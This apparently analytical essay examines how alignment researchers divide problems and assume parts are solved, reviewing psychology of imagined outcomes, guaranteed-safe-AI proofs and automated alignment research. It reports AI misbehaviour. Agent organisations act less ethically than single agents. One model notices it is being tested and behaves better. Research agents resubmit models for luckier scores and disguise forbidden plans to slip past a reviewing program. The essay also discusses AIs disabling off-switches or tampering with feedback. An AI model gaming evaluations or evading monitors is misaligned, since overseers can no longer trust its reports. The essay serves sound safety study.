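The gap does not seem to be an artefact of the AI judge. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also preferred the single agents, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI judge's scores were further apart, at 0.85 to 0.42. Shen and colleagues tried 90 consultancies of different sizes and structures, and how they were arranged did not matter much.

The size of the ethics loss depended heavily on the model. In the consultancy, working as an organisation lowered the ethics score by 0.483 on the same 0-to-1 scale with Opus 4.1, but by only 0.045 with the newer Opus 4.5. In the hospital task, the loss shrank from 0.154 to 0.007. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, because single agents and organisations improved equally with the newer model. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap. GPT-4.1 scored badly both as a single agent and as an organisation, and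 GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

The result is therefore narrower than the title might suggest. Most of the authors work at Anthropic, the standard for Claude was Anthropic's own, and they designed the tasks so that profit and ethics would conflict. All five models date from 2025. But Shen and colleagues claim only that a model can follow its developer's standards when working alone and fail to follow them in an organisation, and a few clear cases are enough to show that.

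One might object that Opus 4.1 was never aligned, because an aligned agent would have asked what its revenue projections were for. The improvement with Opus 4.5 gives this some support. But even a well-intentioned agent may have no way of discovering a harmful plan if a manager divides it into harmless-looking pieces and shows the agent only one. A planner who assumes that alignment is solved has to decide whether the assumption covers one agent or every arrangement of agents that people might try.

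### Trying to help and being able to

Alignment researchers have divided their field in several ways but have rarely agreed that the parts are separable. Kenton and colleagues describe one division that Christiano and Shah discussed in 2018. Researchers would first build an agent that intends to do what a person wants, then make it competent enough to succeed.

Shah liked separating the problem of getting an AI to try to help from the problem of making it help well, because the first contains the most urgent difficulty. An AI that is trying to help may make mistakes, but they are much less likely to cause human extinction, although it could still build a dangerous successor. He also thought that small failures of motivation might do only limited damage. People can already sincerely try to help each other without being able to work out the best possible action. The main drawback is that nobody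 knows how to define mathematically what it means for an AI to try to do something.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, agreed that the division was useful but objected to the priorities that came with it. He thought the division put some crucial and urgent problems under competence, where people would take them less seriously. These included helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. A well-meaning AI could also damage people's values by accident, by giving them power faster than their moral judgement could adapt or by sincerely offering them a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

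Christiano conceded that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most, and regretted building a claim about urgency into his. He still thought the problems needed separate names because they probably call for different methods. He used estimates to justify putting intent first. He saw more than a one-in-three chance that AI would become clearly superhuman within about 20 years, and guessed that misalignment would then destroy 20% of the value of the future, which comes to an expected loss of about 0.3% per year. He thought work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective.

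Shah later guessed that misaligned intent was 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to cause an existential catastrophe if nobody concerned about the long-term future intervened, though he warned that he was making the figures up. Dai put the ratio between 1 and 5, and pointed out that if the risk from misaligned intent was 10%, Shah's ratio would put the risk from persuasion at only 0.1%.

Neither had much evidence for these figures, but the difference matters to a planner who assumes that AIs are trying to help. That assumption removes nearly all of the danger if Shah is right, but may leave as much as half of it if Dai is right.

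### Choosing a goal and training an AI to pursue it

The second division Kenton and colleagues describe is between defining a goal that captures what people want and optimising that goal, for example by reinforcement learning. This division is easier to state mathematically, but its parts are harder to separate than they look, because how good the definition has to be depends on how hard the AI will optimise it.

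Suppose a goal is defined by a program that scores plans, and one plan in a million is terrible but scores higher than any good plan. Someone who uses the program to choose among 1,000 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of picking a terrible one. For an AI that searches ten million, the chance is over 99.99%. The same definition is adequate for the first search and useless for the second, so a researcher who says "assume we have defined the goal well enough" has also assumed something about the optimiser, such as how many plans it will search.

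A correct definition might not be enough either. Kenton and colleagues note that a capable agent with the right goal may still tamper with the channel people use to give it feedback, or disable its off-switch. They treat these incentives as a separate problem that neither division covers.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed another division in 2019. Outer alignment means matching the objective used in training to what the designers intend. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective, even in situations its training didn't cover. The two seem like natural halves of a plan, because if the objective is right and the system pursues it, the system will do what its designers want.

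The title of Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) summarises his objection to this plan. The first half requires an objective that remains correct however cleverly an AI tries to exploit it. Turner is 95% confident that any attempt at such an objective will give some inputs a high score for the wrong reasons. The second half requires an AI that cares only about the objective, and that AI will look for those inputs. The designers will have built a system in which one part tries to deceive another, and will then have to make sure that it fails. He compares this to making an AI that cares only about toasters and arranging the world so that it can get them only by making diamonds, when it would be better to make an AI that cares about diamonds.

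Turner thinks the mistake is to treat a training objective as a description of the goal. He compares the objective to a chisel, which need not look like the statue. If a trainer rewards an agent for putting away rubbish, training strengthens whatever computations led the agent to do so, but the agent need not end up wanting rewards. Turner therefore thinks researchers should ask which rewards would produce the values they want, even if maximising those rewards would be terrible. He points out that people's values developed without anyone writing down a perfect objective and getting children to pursue nothing else.

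He also reinterprets researchers' failure to specify even simple goals, such as filling the universe with diamond, which they had taken as evidence that alignment is hard. If they failed because no objective can hold up under that kind of search, their failure is evidence only that they should stop looking for such an objective.

Turner's criticism of the two-part plan is convincing, and both of the plan's problems may be impossible to solve, but his alternative is much less developed. Choosing rewards for the values they will produce requires knowing how training shapes values. Nobody has solved that problem, and Turner himself says that researchers could control this process "if we knew what we were doing". His only example is people, and plenty of them grow up to lie or to seek power.

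He is surely right that an AI can be safe without either half. If the training objective is slightly wrong and the system pursues it imperfectly, the two faults might cancel, as the monopoly and the pollution did. Most useful AI products today pursue imperfect objectives imperfectly, and making one follow its objective exactly could make it more dangerous. If outer alignment isn't necessary, a plan that starts "assume outer alignment is solved" may depend on something nobody needs, much as mathematicians didn't need the Riemann hypothesis for a fast primality test.

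Christiano, whose description of the plan Turner quotes, doesn't think anyone can look at an AI and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner. He uses the terms mainly for one strategy with two steps. Limiting the terms this way seems sensible, because someone following that strategy needs both steps and can usefully assume one is done while working on the other.

### Can safety come before values?

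Many researchers hope to make AI safe before dealing with human values, by finding general methods to keep an AI obedient or limit its effects whatever people turn out to value. Armstrong argues that this cannot work, and that alignment has to aim at human values from the start. An AI that has no effect on the world is useless, so the goal is to prevent only large or dangerous effects, and what counts as large or dangerous depends on what people value. In the valley from the earlier example, the villagers might not mind a new road that moves thousands of tonnes of earth, but might never forgive the flooding of their graveyard, which would move very little.

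Dai makes a similar point about the advice to avoid irreversible actions until we understand our values. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think that preventing space colonisation matters most. To that person, almost any other use of resources is an irreversible loss. An AI that is very unsure what people value would have trouble finding any action that is safe under all the values they might hold.

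Shah accepts that any safe AI needs some information about human values, but he thinks this is a weak conclusion. Language models already contained a lot of this information when GPT-3 was new, and keeping it out would be hard. An AI needs to do what a well-motivated assistant would do, which includes asking when it isn't sure. It can do that without knowing everything about human values, such as the answers to exotic philosophical questions.

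Armstrong's test case is an AI whose actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, when either would put the world in an unfamiliar situation. Shah would have the AI describe the two possibilities, give true and useful information about their consequences, and let people choose. If their answer depended on the order of the questions, the AI should ask how they want to be asked. If that didn't settle the matter, it could pick at random, or make its best guess if there was no time to ask. He expects most cases in which an AI fails because it doesn't know enough about human values to be unlikely, unimportant or solvable by asking.

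Dai replied that asking doesn't help if someone has already manipulated the person who answers. Suppose a friend sends you a philosophical argument that another AI designed to be persuasive. Reading such messages may leave you with somebody else's values, but if you discard them all, you can no longer discuss philosophy with your friends. Shah suggested that your own AI could warn you that there were equally persuasive arguments on the other side. Dai answered that people also fall for bad counterarguments, so the warning would be true of every argument, and reading the counterarguments wouldn't be safe either. Shah thought you would be in trouble only if your AI couldn't recognise persuasion, which he saw no reason to expect. He also thought Dai had changed the subject, since in many of Dai's examples the AI knows what people want and something else goes wrong.

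Shah has the stronger argument about how much an AI needs to know. An AI that can ask the council doesn't have to decide for itself whether the village matters more than the town, but it must recognise which of its many decisions are worth asking about and ask without steering the answer. Those abilities also depend on values, so researchers can postpone most, but not all, of the problem of human values.

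Current models probably know enough to recognise many of these cases, but it is less clear whether they act on what they know. In Shen and colleagues' bank scenario, some agents raised ethical concerns about the plan. The organisation responded by advising the bank to keep records that would help it defend the plan to regulators.

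## How supposing something affects what people believe

Even when two problems are separable, a researcher who spends months supposing that one of them is solved may come to expect that somebody will solve it. If his confidence rises without new evidence, he will put too much effort into plans that depend on a solution. Psychologists have tested whether supposing something makes people more confident of it, though mostly with elections and sport.

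### Imagining an outcome

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Kitzmann and Mistele note in *The Availability Heuristic* that the students knew the scenario was hypothetical. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined that the previous college football champions would have a good or bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

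Some of the students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely, because it then comes to mind more easily.

Direct replications of the election experiment are hard to find, but other psychologists have got similar results with different material. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave people the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done something, such as killing himself or contributing to the Peace Corps. People thought the event more likely after explaining it, even though they knew it was invented. Craig Anderson found that confidence raised this way was still higher a week later.

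Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed these experiments and proposed that people who explain or imagine a possibility temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. On his account, this changes how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they weigh it, and they pay less attention to other possibilities. If Koehler is right, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

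Koehler's theory predicts that an alignment researcher who supposes that interpretability is solved will become more confident that it will be. Carroll's experiments don't test this, because the students in them imagined the outcome itself, whereas a researcher usually asks what to do next and may never think about how anybody solved interpretability.

### Explaining a rival outcome

The bias has an easy remedy, at least in the laboratory. For *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Hirt and Markman recruited 115 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about baseball and gave them detailed reports on the seven teams in one division. Most of them explained how the Montreal Expos might have finished first, and some of these next explained how another team might have won. Everyone then estimated the chance that the Expos would win.

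| What people explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team that nobody expected to do well, and explaining how they might win hardly reduced the bias. Explaining how the Cardinals or the Cubs might win removed most or all of it. People who did this moved the Philadelphia Phillies up from about third place to second in their predictions, but didn't think much better of the Cardinals or the Cubs. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. People who have explained how one plausible rival might win seem to start considering other rivals too.

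The remedy only restored the judgement people would have made without explaining anything, and that judgement was not very good. People who explained nothing ranked the Phillies slightly above the Expos. If they had also given the Phillies at least 46%, they would have had at most 8% left for the other five teams.

Explaining a second outcome can remove the bias even if it isn't the opposite of the first. In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, 548 students read about a coming match between two invented school football teams. Students who explained a convincing win by one team favoured that team, but the bias disappeared if they also explained a close win by the same team. These students still remembered mainly the facts that favoured that team. Apparently, seeing that the match could go in more than one way was enough to remove the bias.

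A planner who has supposed that interpretability is solved by 2035 could therefore spend ten minutes explaining how it might still be unsolved. The explanation has to be plausible. For example, methods that work on one generation of models might miss something important in the next. An asteroid that ends all research would be too implausible to help. Resolving to be fair is probably not enough, since Hirt and Markman cite an earlier experiment in which people stayed biased when told to be unbiased, but not when told to consider the opposite. Sieck (2007) found in two experiments that people were less overconfident when they judged each option independently.

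### Plans and mechanisms

People can become overconfident just by thinking about their own plans, even when no one asks them to suppose anything. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and about 30% finished in the time they had predicted. Even when they supposed that everything would go as badly as possible, their average prediction was only 48.6 days.

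Buehler and colleagues found that people making such predictions think about the steps of the plan and pay little attention to how long similar work took them before. When they remember being late, they find reasons why it doesn't apply this time. They didn't underestimate how long other people would take, so asking an outsider might help a planner. *Backward planning* cites later studies that found the same optimism in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

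Other remedies are less certain. Lawrence Sanna and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2004 that students made better predictions after listing reasons they might do poorly in an exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues failed to replicate this result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018).

Planners may also believe they understand the assumed solution better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overrate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. People rated how well they understood a device, wrote out step by step how it works, and then rated themselves again, usually lower. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon can also expose the illusion. Planners can mistakenly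 think they understand "a reliable method of interpretability" at least as easily as they can a zip, and they can't check by examining the method, because it doesn't exist yet.

Writing out the mechanism may not make people less attached to their conclusions. An influential set of experiments seemed to show that people hold less extreme views about a policy after trying to explain exactly how it would work. Crawford (2021) repeated these experiments with more than a thousand people in total. They reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their views were as extreme as before. A researcher who tries to describe his assumed solution may similarly discover that he can't, yet carry on with the plan.

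Giving reasons for what one already thinks, as opposed to explaining how something works, tends to strengthen the belief. In an experiment by Sieck (1999), people who gave reasons for their judgements of analogies rated the analogies as sounder and became worse at telling a real similarity from a superficial one. This is a concern for arguments about future AI, which rely heavily on analogies.

### Students and researchers

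Most participants in these experiments were students who spent a few minutes on a question they would never have to think about again. None of the experiments tested people who work on alignment. The experiments show that supposing something can raise confidence in it, but they don't measure how large the effect is in people who suppose it as part of their job.

Supposing something may affect alignment researchers more or less than it affected the people in these experiments. Hirt and Markman found that the people who knew most about baseball were swayed least by explaining an Expos win (the correlation was −0.41), and alignment researchers know their subject well. But even that group of fans raised its estimate by an average of 23 percentage points. Researchers also suppose the same thing repeatedly, and later experiments found that repetition makes an imagined event seem even more likely.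 Being clear about the assumption doesn't obviously help either. Shah may be right that someone thinking alone knows roughly what he has assumed, but Carroll's students were swayed even though they knew exactly what they had imagined.

The effects may also be smaller than reported. When researchers recently repeated findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, about half held up, and the typical effect was less than half its original size. I would trust the direction of the imagination effect, which several groups have found with different materials, but I wouldn't assume a 23-point effect in anyone's research planning.

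A direct test would not be hard to run. Psychologists could ask alignment researchers to estimate the chance that interpretability will be solved by 2035. Half of the researchers would then spend an afternoon planning on the assumption that it will be, while the other half did an unrelated task. Afterward, everyone would estimate the chance again.

### Multiplying the steps

Even a small bias matters when a plan depends on several assumptions. If five things must go right, and a planner gives each an 80% chance assuming all the earlier ones have gone right, his estimate for all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If his confidence in each step has crept up from a correct 70%, the estimate should be 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so he has nearly doubled the plan's apparent chance of success.

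Multiplying the chances of a plan's steps gives its overall chance of success only if the planner estimated each step on the supposition that the earlier ones succeeded. If he estimated each step by itself, five figures of 80% are compatible with any overall chance from 0 to 80%. The overall chance is 80% if a single cause makes all five steps succeed or fail together. It is 0 if exactly one step always fails, which is possible because the five 20% chances of failure add up to 100%.

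Steps in a research plan often succeed for the same reasons. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy or hard, and each step in a five-step plan has a 95% chance of success if it is easy and a 65% chance if it is hard. Each step then has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.65⁵, or about 44%. After four successes, alignment is probably easy, so the fifth step has about a 90% chance. A planner who multiplies the five 80% chances together treats the steps as independent and is too pessimistic.

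Yudkowsky calls a more general form of this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the reasoning was weak. If Trump survived the first five stages, Silver's reasons for doubting him were probably wrong, so Trump's chance at the sixth should have been much higher than 50%.

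Yudkowsky also thinks people are reluctant to say that a step is almost certain. Someone who never gives a step more than a 90% chance will give a twenty-step plan at most a 12% chance, however easy the steps are, and dividing the same plan into more steps will lower the estimate further. A list of stages also usually follows only one route to the outcome, when there may be others.

Adding up routes can also mislead in the other direction, by making success look too likely. Shah describes someone who thinks of ten alignment schemes that all depend on the same feature of the world, which has a 10% chance of being present. If the schemes were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one worked. But they all fail if the feature is missing, so the chance that any of them works is at most 10%.

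### Whether good properties come together

In late 2021, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed why people disagree so much about the prospects for AI. Yudkowsky thought that optimists describe their plans too abstractly. An optimist can say that a helpful AI would be extremely powerful while imagining one that supplies complete instructions for microscopic factories, then say that it would be extremely safe while imagining one that gives a mathematician a hint. He never has to describe one AI that is both. If he did describe the AI that designs factories, he would notice that no person could check all its instructions.

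Later in the conversation, Yudkowsky claimed that people who base their forecasts on any consistent and reasonable story about how an AI works inside will be less optimistic than people who freely combine the features they would like it to have. Shah replied that he didn't understand why this should be true of *any* such story.

In the forum discussion that followed, a reader defended Yudkowsky with an example from lab-grown meat. The reader said that forecasters expected progress on every measure at once, even though larger tanks improve some measures and smaller tanks improve the others. The same reader had once refused to believe Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings can have certain attractive properties all at once, and accepted it only after trying to write a voting rule that had them.

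Shah agreed that someone who looks for a combination of desirable features without checking that they are compatible will find solutions that don't exist. He said he was instead estimating how likely the world is to have each feature a plan needs, then multiplying those probabilities. That method can give an estimate that is too high or too low. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that a number is both, but the true chance is 0. Multiplying also gives a 12.5% chance that a number is both even and divisible by 4, but the true chance is 25% because every multiple of 4 is even.

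His practical example was OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game *Dota 2*. OpenAI trained it with a fairly standard method on an enormous scale, and in 2019 it beat the world champions. Beforehand, it would have been reasonable to think that such a program needed to plan in stages, cooperate with teammates, work out what it couldn't see and understand cause and effect, and to conclude that nobody would soon build one that did all of this.

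The disagreement therefore depends on whether the properties people want from an AI tend to conflict or to occur together. I think Yudkowsky's "any" is too strong, because Shah's example shows that one method can supply several abilities that looked like separate problems. But Yudkowsky was talking mainly about power and safety, and success at *Dota* is no evidence about how those two relate. Anyone who assumes a powerful and safe AI should at least describe one task it would do and say who would check the result.

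### Assumptions that nobody lists

A planner can multiply the probabilities of only the assumptions he has noticed. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, Adam Shimi, then a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, described six assumptions that he thinks people carry over from ordinary science and engineering without examining them.

Engineers normally know roughly how much force a bridge must withstand, but nobody knows a useful upper limit on what future AI systems could do. Scientists can usually experiment on the thing they study, but the systems that worried Shimi didn't exist yet. Engineers can also try again after a failure. People reached the Moon because engineers kept fixing the parts of the Apollo rockets that shook, blew up or warped in testing. But a first failure with a powerful enough AI might leave nobody to fix it.

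The other three concern prediction. It is often safe to forecast a system's future from the average of what it could do now, as physicists do with gas in a box, but a capable AI might steer the world towards outcomes that are now very improbable. Researchers like to study things in isolation, but attackers have broken secure computer systems by measuring the processor's power use, which the designers' models left out. And people expect a system to respond to an intervention as a ball responds to a push, but when a drug blocks some of the signalling pathways a tumour uses, the tumour may adapt and rely on others.

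Shimi points out that these assumptions affect one another. If nobody can limit the damage from a first failure, researchers can't safely learn from failures, so they can't wait until they have the dangerous system. Multiplying the probabilities of the six assumptions as if they were independent would therefore be wrong.

Shimi offers little evidence that alignment researchers overlook these assumptions, and he says that most acknowledge the lack of direct access. Some researchers state their assumptions openly. Christiano, for instance, says that his low-stakes problem depends on being able to retrain a system after it makes mistakes. Shimi doesn't object to assuming a convenient limit as a first step, provided that someone later shows that the limit holds or finds a way to enforce it. Otherwise, he writes, it is "not an argument, just a wish".

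If the five-step plan also depends on being able to try again after a failure, and the chance of this is 70% when everything else has gone right, the plan's chance of success falls from 33% to 23%. A planner who never noticed this sixth assumption has in effect given it a probability of 100%.

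## Research plans that wait for another solution

Some alignment researchers state what their plans assume. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) starts by observing that people in the field often describe a complicated scheme for aligning AI, mention that it would work better with excellent interpretability tools, and then go back to the scheme. Wentworth argues that with tools that good, engineers could set an AI's goal directly and wouldn't need the scheme.

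### Rewiring an AI's goal

Wentworth's plan, "Just Retarget the Search", needs two assumptions besides the tools. The first is that a capable AI will contain a general-purpose search process, a part that can take any goal and look for ways to achieve it. The second is that the AI will have its own internal concept of whatever its designers want it to aim at, such as what the user intends. Engineers would find both and make the concept the goal of the search. That would solve inner alignment, because the engineers would have put the objective in by hand.

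The plan assumes that interpretability is solved in a strong sense. In a weaker sense, researchers might only be able to tell that certain neurons become active when a model considers pathogens. To retarget a search, they would have to recognise the search process, probably while it was still forming during training, and write a goal in whatever terms the AI uses internally. Somebody would still have to choose the goal. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

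He recommends it as a baseline because it removes one hard problem completely, whereas he thinks many other proposals only move the hard part around in a "shell game". He adds that if his assumptions fail, many of those proposals are probably in trouble too.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Shah agreed about the baseline but still preferred the complicated schemes, partly because they can use worse tools. For example, in a debate between two AIs, one AI could point out that its opponent's neurons for synthesising pathogens were active. The judge would learn something from this even if nobody understood the rest of the network, but it would not help an engineer replace the opponent's goal.

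Shah also doubted that the systems people worry about will contain a search that anyone can redirect. An AI that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It may compare ten plans, or a million, in which case most of its skill lies in coming up with them. An engineer who changed only the rule for choosing among the plans might leave the AI with options that suit its old goal.

Wentworth answered that shortcuts for finding plans need not be specific to one goal. A program searching a maze can save time by first trying squares that are closer to the exit in a straight line, and this helps wherever the exit is. Another commenter offered chess as a counterexample. Programs such as Stockfish are strong partly because they contain much knowledge about which positions win, including tables of solved endgames. If a programmer changed Stockfish's goal from winning to having as many pawns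 as possible, the tables would be useless.

Some evidence from small networks supports Wentworth's view. In 2023 Turner and colleagues studied a network that had learned to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. They found parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could sometimes send the mouse elsewhere by altering them. This falls far short of rewriting a frontier language model's goals. That would require a complete understanding of the model, which some researchers no longer aim for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from late 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained why his team had turned to more limited, practical uses of interpretability.

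One of Nanda's examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests for misalignment found no misbehaviour, but researchers then realised that the model had noticed it was being tested. When Anthropic's interpretability team suppressed internal signals connected with this suspicion, the model behaved worse in some tests. The researchers didn't need to understand the whole network to discover that the original results made the model look better behaved than it was. So far the evidence favours Shah's preference for plans that can use partial tools over Wentworth's plan, which gets almost nothing from interpretability until the tools are very good.

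### A proof that depends on a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a family of plans with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that others can check, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

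Suppose the council in the flooded valley has built its dam, and an AI operates the gates. The reservoir covers a square kilometre. According to the world model, at most 500 cubic metres of water flow in each second. The gates can release 600. The specification is that water must never go over the top of the dam. If a controller fully opens the gates whenever the water comes within two metres of the top, a verifier can easily prove that the controller meets the specification, because the level can't rise while the gates are fully open.

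Then a storm brings in 700 cubic metres a second. Even with the gates open, the reservoir gains 100 cubic metres a second, fills the last two metres in about five and a half hours, and overflows, although the proof contains no mistake. The specification could also have been too narrow, since it doesn't cover the town, which the controller may flood by releasing 600 cubic metres a second.

This kind of guarantee can be a probability. If the verifier proves that the chance of an overflow is below one in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters, the council can be sure only that the risk is below about 5%. Improving the proof would hardly change that figure, so the council should spend its money on measuring floods.

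Researchers have made the clearest progress on the verifier. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program has fewer than 10,000 lines, but the proof took years and runs to about 200,000. AI can now do some of this work. In 2025 Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer could check line by line.

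Better provers don't supply the other two components. The proof about seL4 holds only if the hardware works as described, and in 2018 researchers disclosed flaws in common processors that let programs read data they shouldn't have access to. No proof about the software alone could have ruled those out. A general-purpose AI is harder still, because its world model would have to cover anything it might say to a person and what the person might then do. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that building such models is a major challenge, and discuss weaker and stronger versions of each component. On present evidence, the plan suits a dam controller much better than an AI that gives advice. But they state their assumptions clearly, as Miller did with his test for primes.

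### Leaving the research to AI

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan with a less obvious assumption. Developers build AI agents that can do alignment research and confirm that they aren't scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help people study the next generation and estimate the chance that it is scheming. If the estimate is reliable and low, the new generation joins the workforce and helps assess its successor. People hand over more of the work with each generation.

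The plan needs AI agents that do research and that people can either trust or check. On a weak reading, agents can improve a score that people have chosen, and people can confirm that it improved. This would produce better training methods. On a strong reading, agents can judge whether a more capable AI is safe, and people can rely on that judgement. Only the strong reading would be enough for the plan to work all the way to superintelligence.

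The evidence for the weak reading is now good. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small language models, including flattering users, deceiving them, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor, and shared their results with one another.

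Chen and colleagues tried to make the scores hard to fake. They used three to five benchmarks for each fault, measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each, and took the geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. A method didn't count if it made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

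For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using varied benchmarks seems to have been essential, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the researchers' methods on all seven faults the researchers worked on. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. Chen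 and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that agents can supply promising methods in quantities that people can't match.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these were fairly harmless, because the agent only resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. But in eight attempts, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating attempts. They acknowledge that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

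Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker model. People had chosen the measure of success in that work too. Agents have done much worse when no one gives them a score to improve.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, more money for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

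The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement was poor. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as findings. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times, and these reviews raised many of the objections the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

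Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the model. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, neither of which tested the whole alignment plan, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues intend to repeat the experiment with newer models, and the results could change quickly.

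Better models might not remove Bowkis and colleagues' main worry, which is about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A task is crisp if experts can readily agree whether an answer is right, and fuzzy if they can't. If people train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether for much of the nineteenth century before experiments corrected them, but an error about whether a powerful AI is safe may come to light only after somebody has deployed it.

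Researchers can also make errors when they combine results that are individually sound. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in a thousand. But all ten may depend on the same theory of how models behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore provide no evidence about scheming, the chance of scheming is about 5%.

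Carlsmith is more hopeful in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, though he thinks the attempt could easily fail because people can't evaluate the work, the AIs deliberately do it badly, or there isn't enough time. He separates empirical research, where experiments give some feedback, from conceptual research, where good arguments are hard to tell from bad ones. He hopes that automated empirical research will come first and later help people get trustworthy conceptual work from AIs. Chen and colleagues' results support the first half of this, but there is little evidence yet on the second.

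### Delegating work and planning to delegate it

Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objects to the claim that every AI company's plan is to leave alignment to its AIs. He compares using AIs as researchers to hiring people. A manager with a lot of work wants to hire competent staff, including some more competent than himself, and has to guard against hiring someone whose work only looks good, but nobody would say that the manager's plan for AI safety is "hire people". Google DeepMind's published approach relies on methods such as better oversight, training and monitoring, and faster research by AI is mainly a background assumption.

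A critic accepted the comparison of AI models to employees, but imagined employees who think fifty times faster than everyone else, with ten thousand copies of each. If the manager puts some of them in charge of recruitment and they turn out to be untrustworthy, they may hire more like themselves until the manager loses control. The critic thought current models already bluff and cheat more often than a company would accept from a person. Shah replied that people mislead their managers too, and are better at not getting caught. He said he would be far more optimistic if these were the only kind of problem. But he agreed that good behaviour so far is weak evidence about scheming, because the models are not yet very capable.

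His distinction is useful because two laboratories can both truthfully say that they are automating alignment research while depending on it in different ways. If the agents perform poorly, a laboratory that uses them to write the code for its interpretability experiments will make slower progress, while one with no other idea of how to align its next model will be left without a plan.

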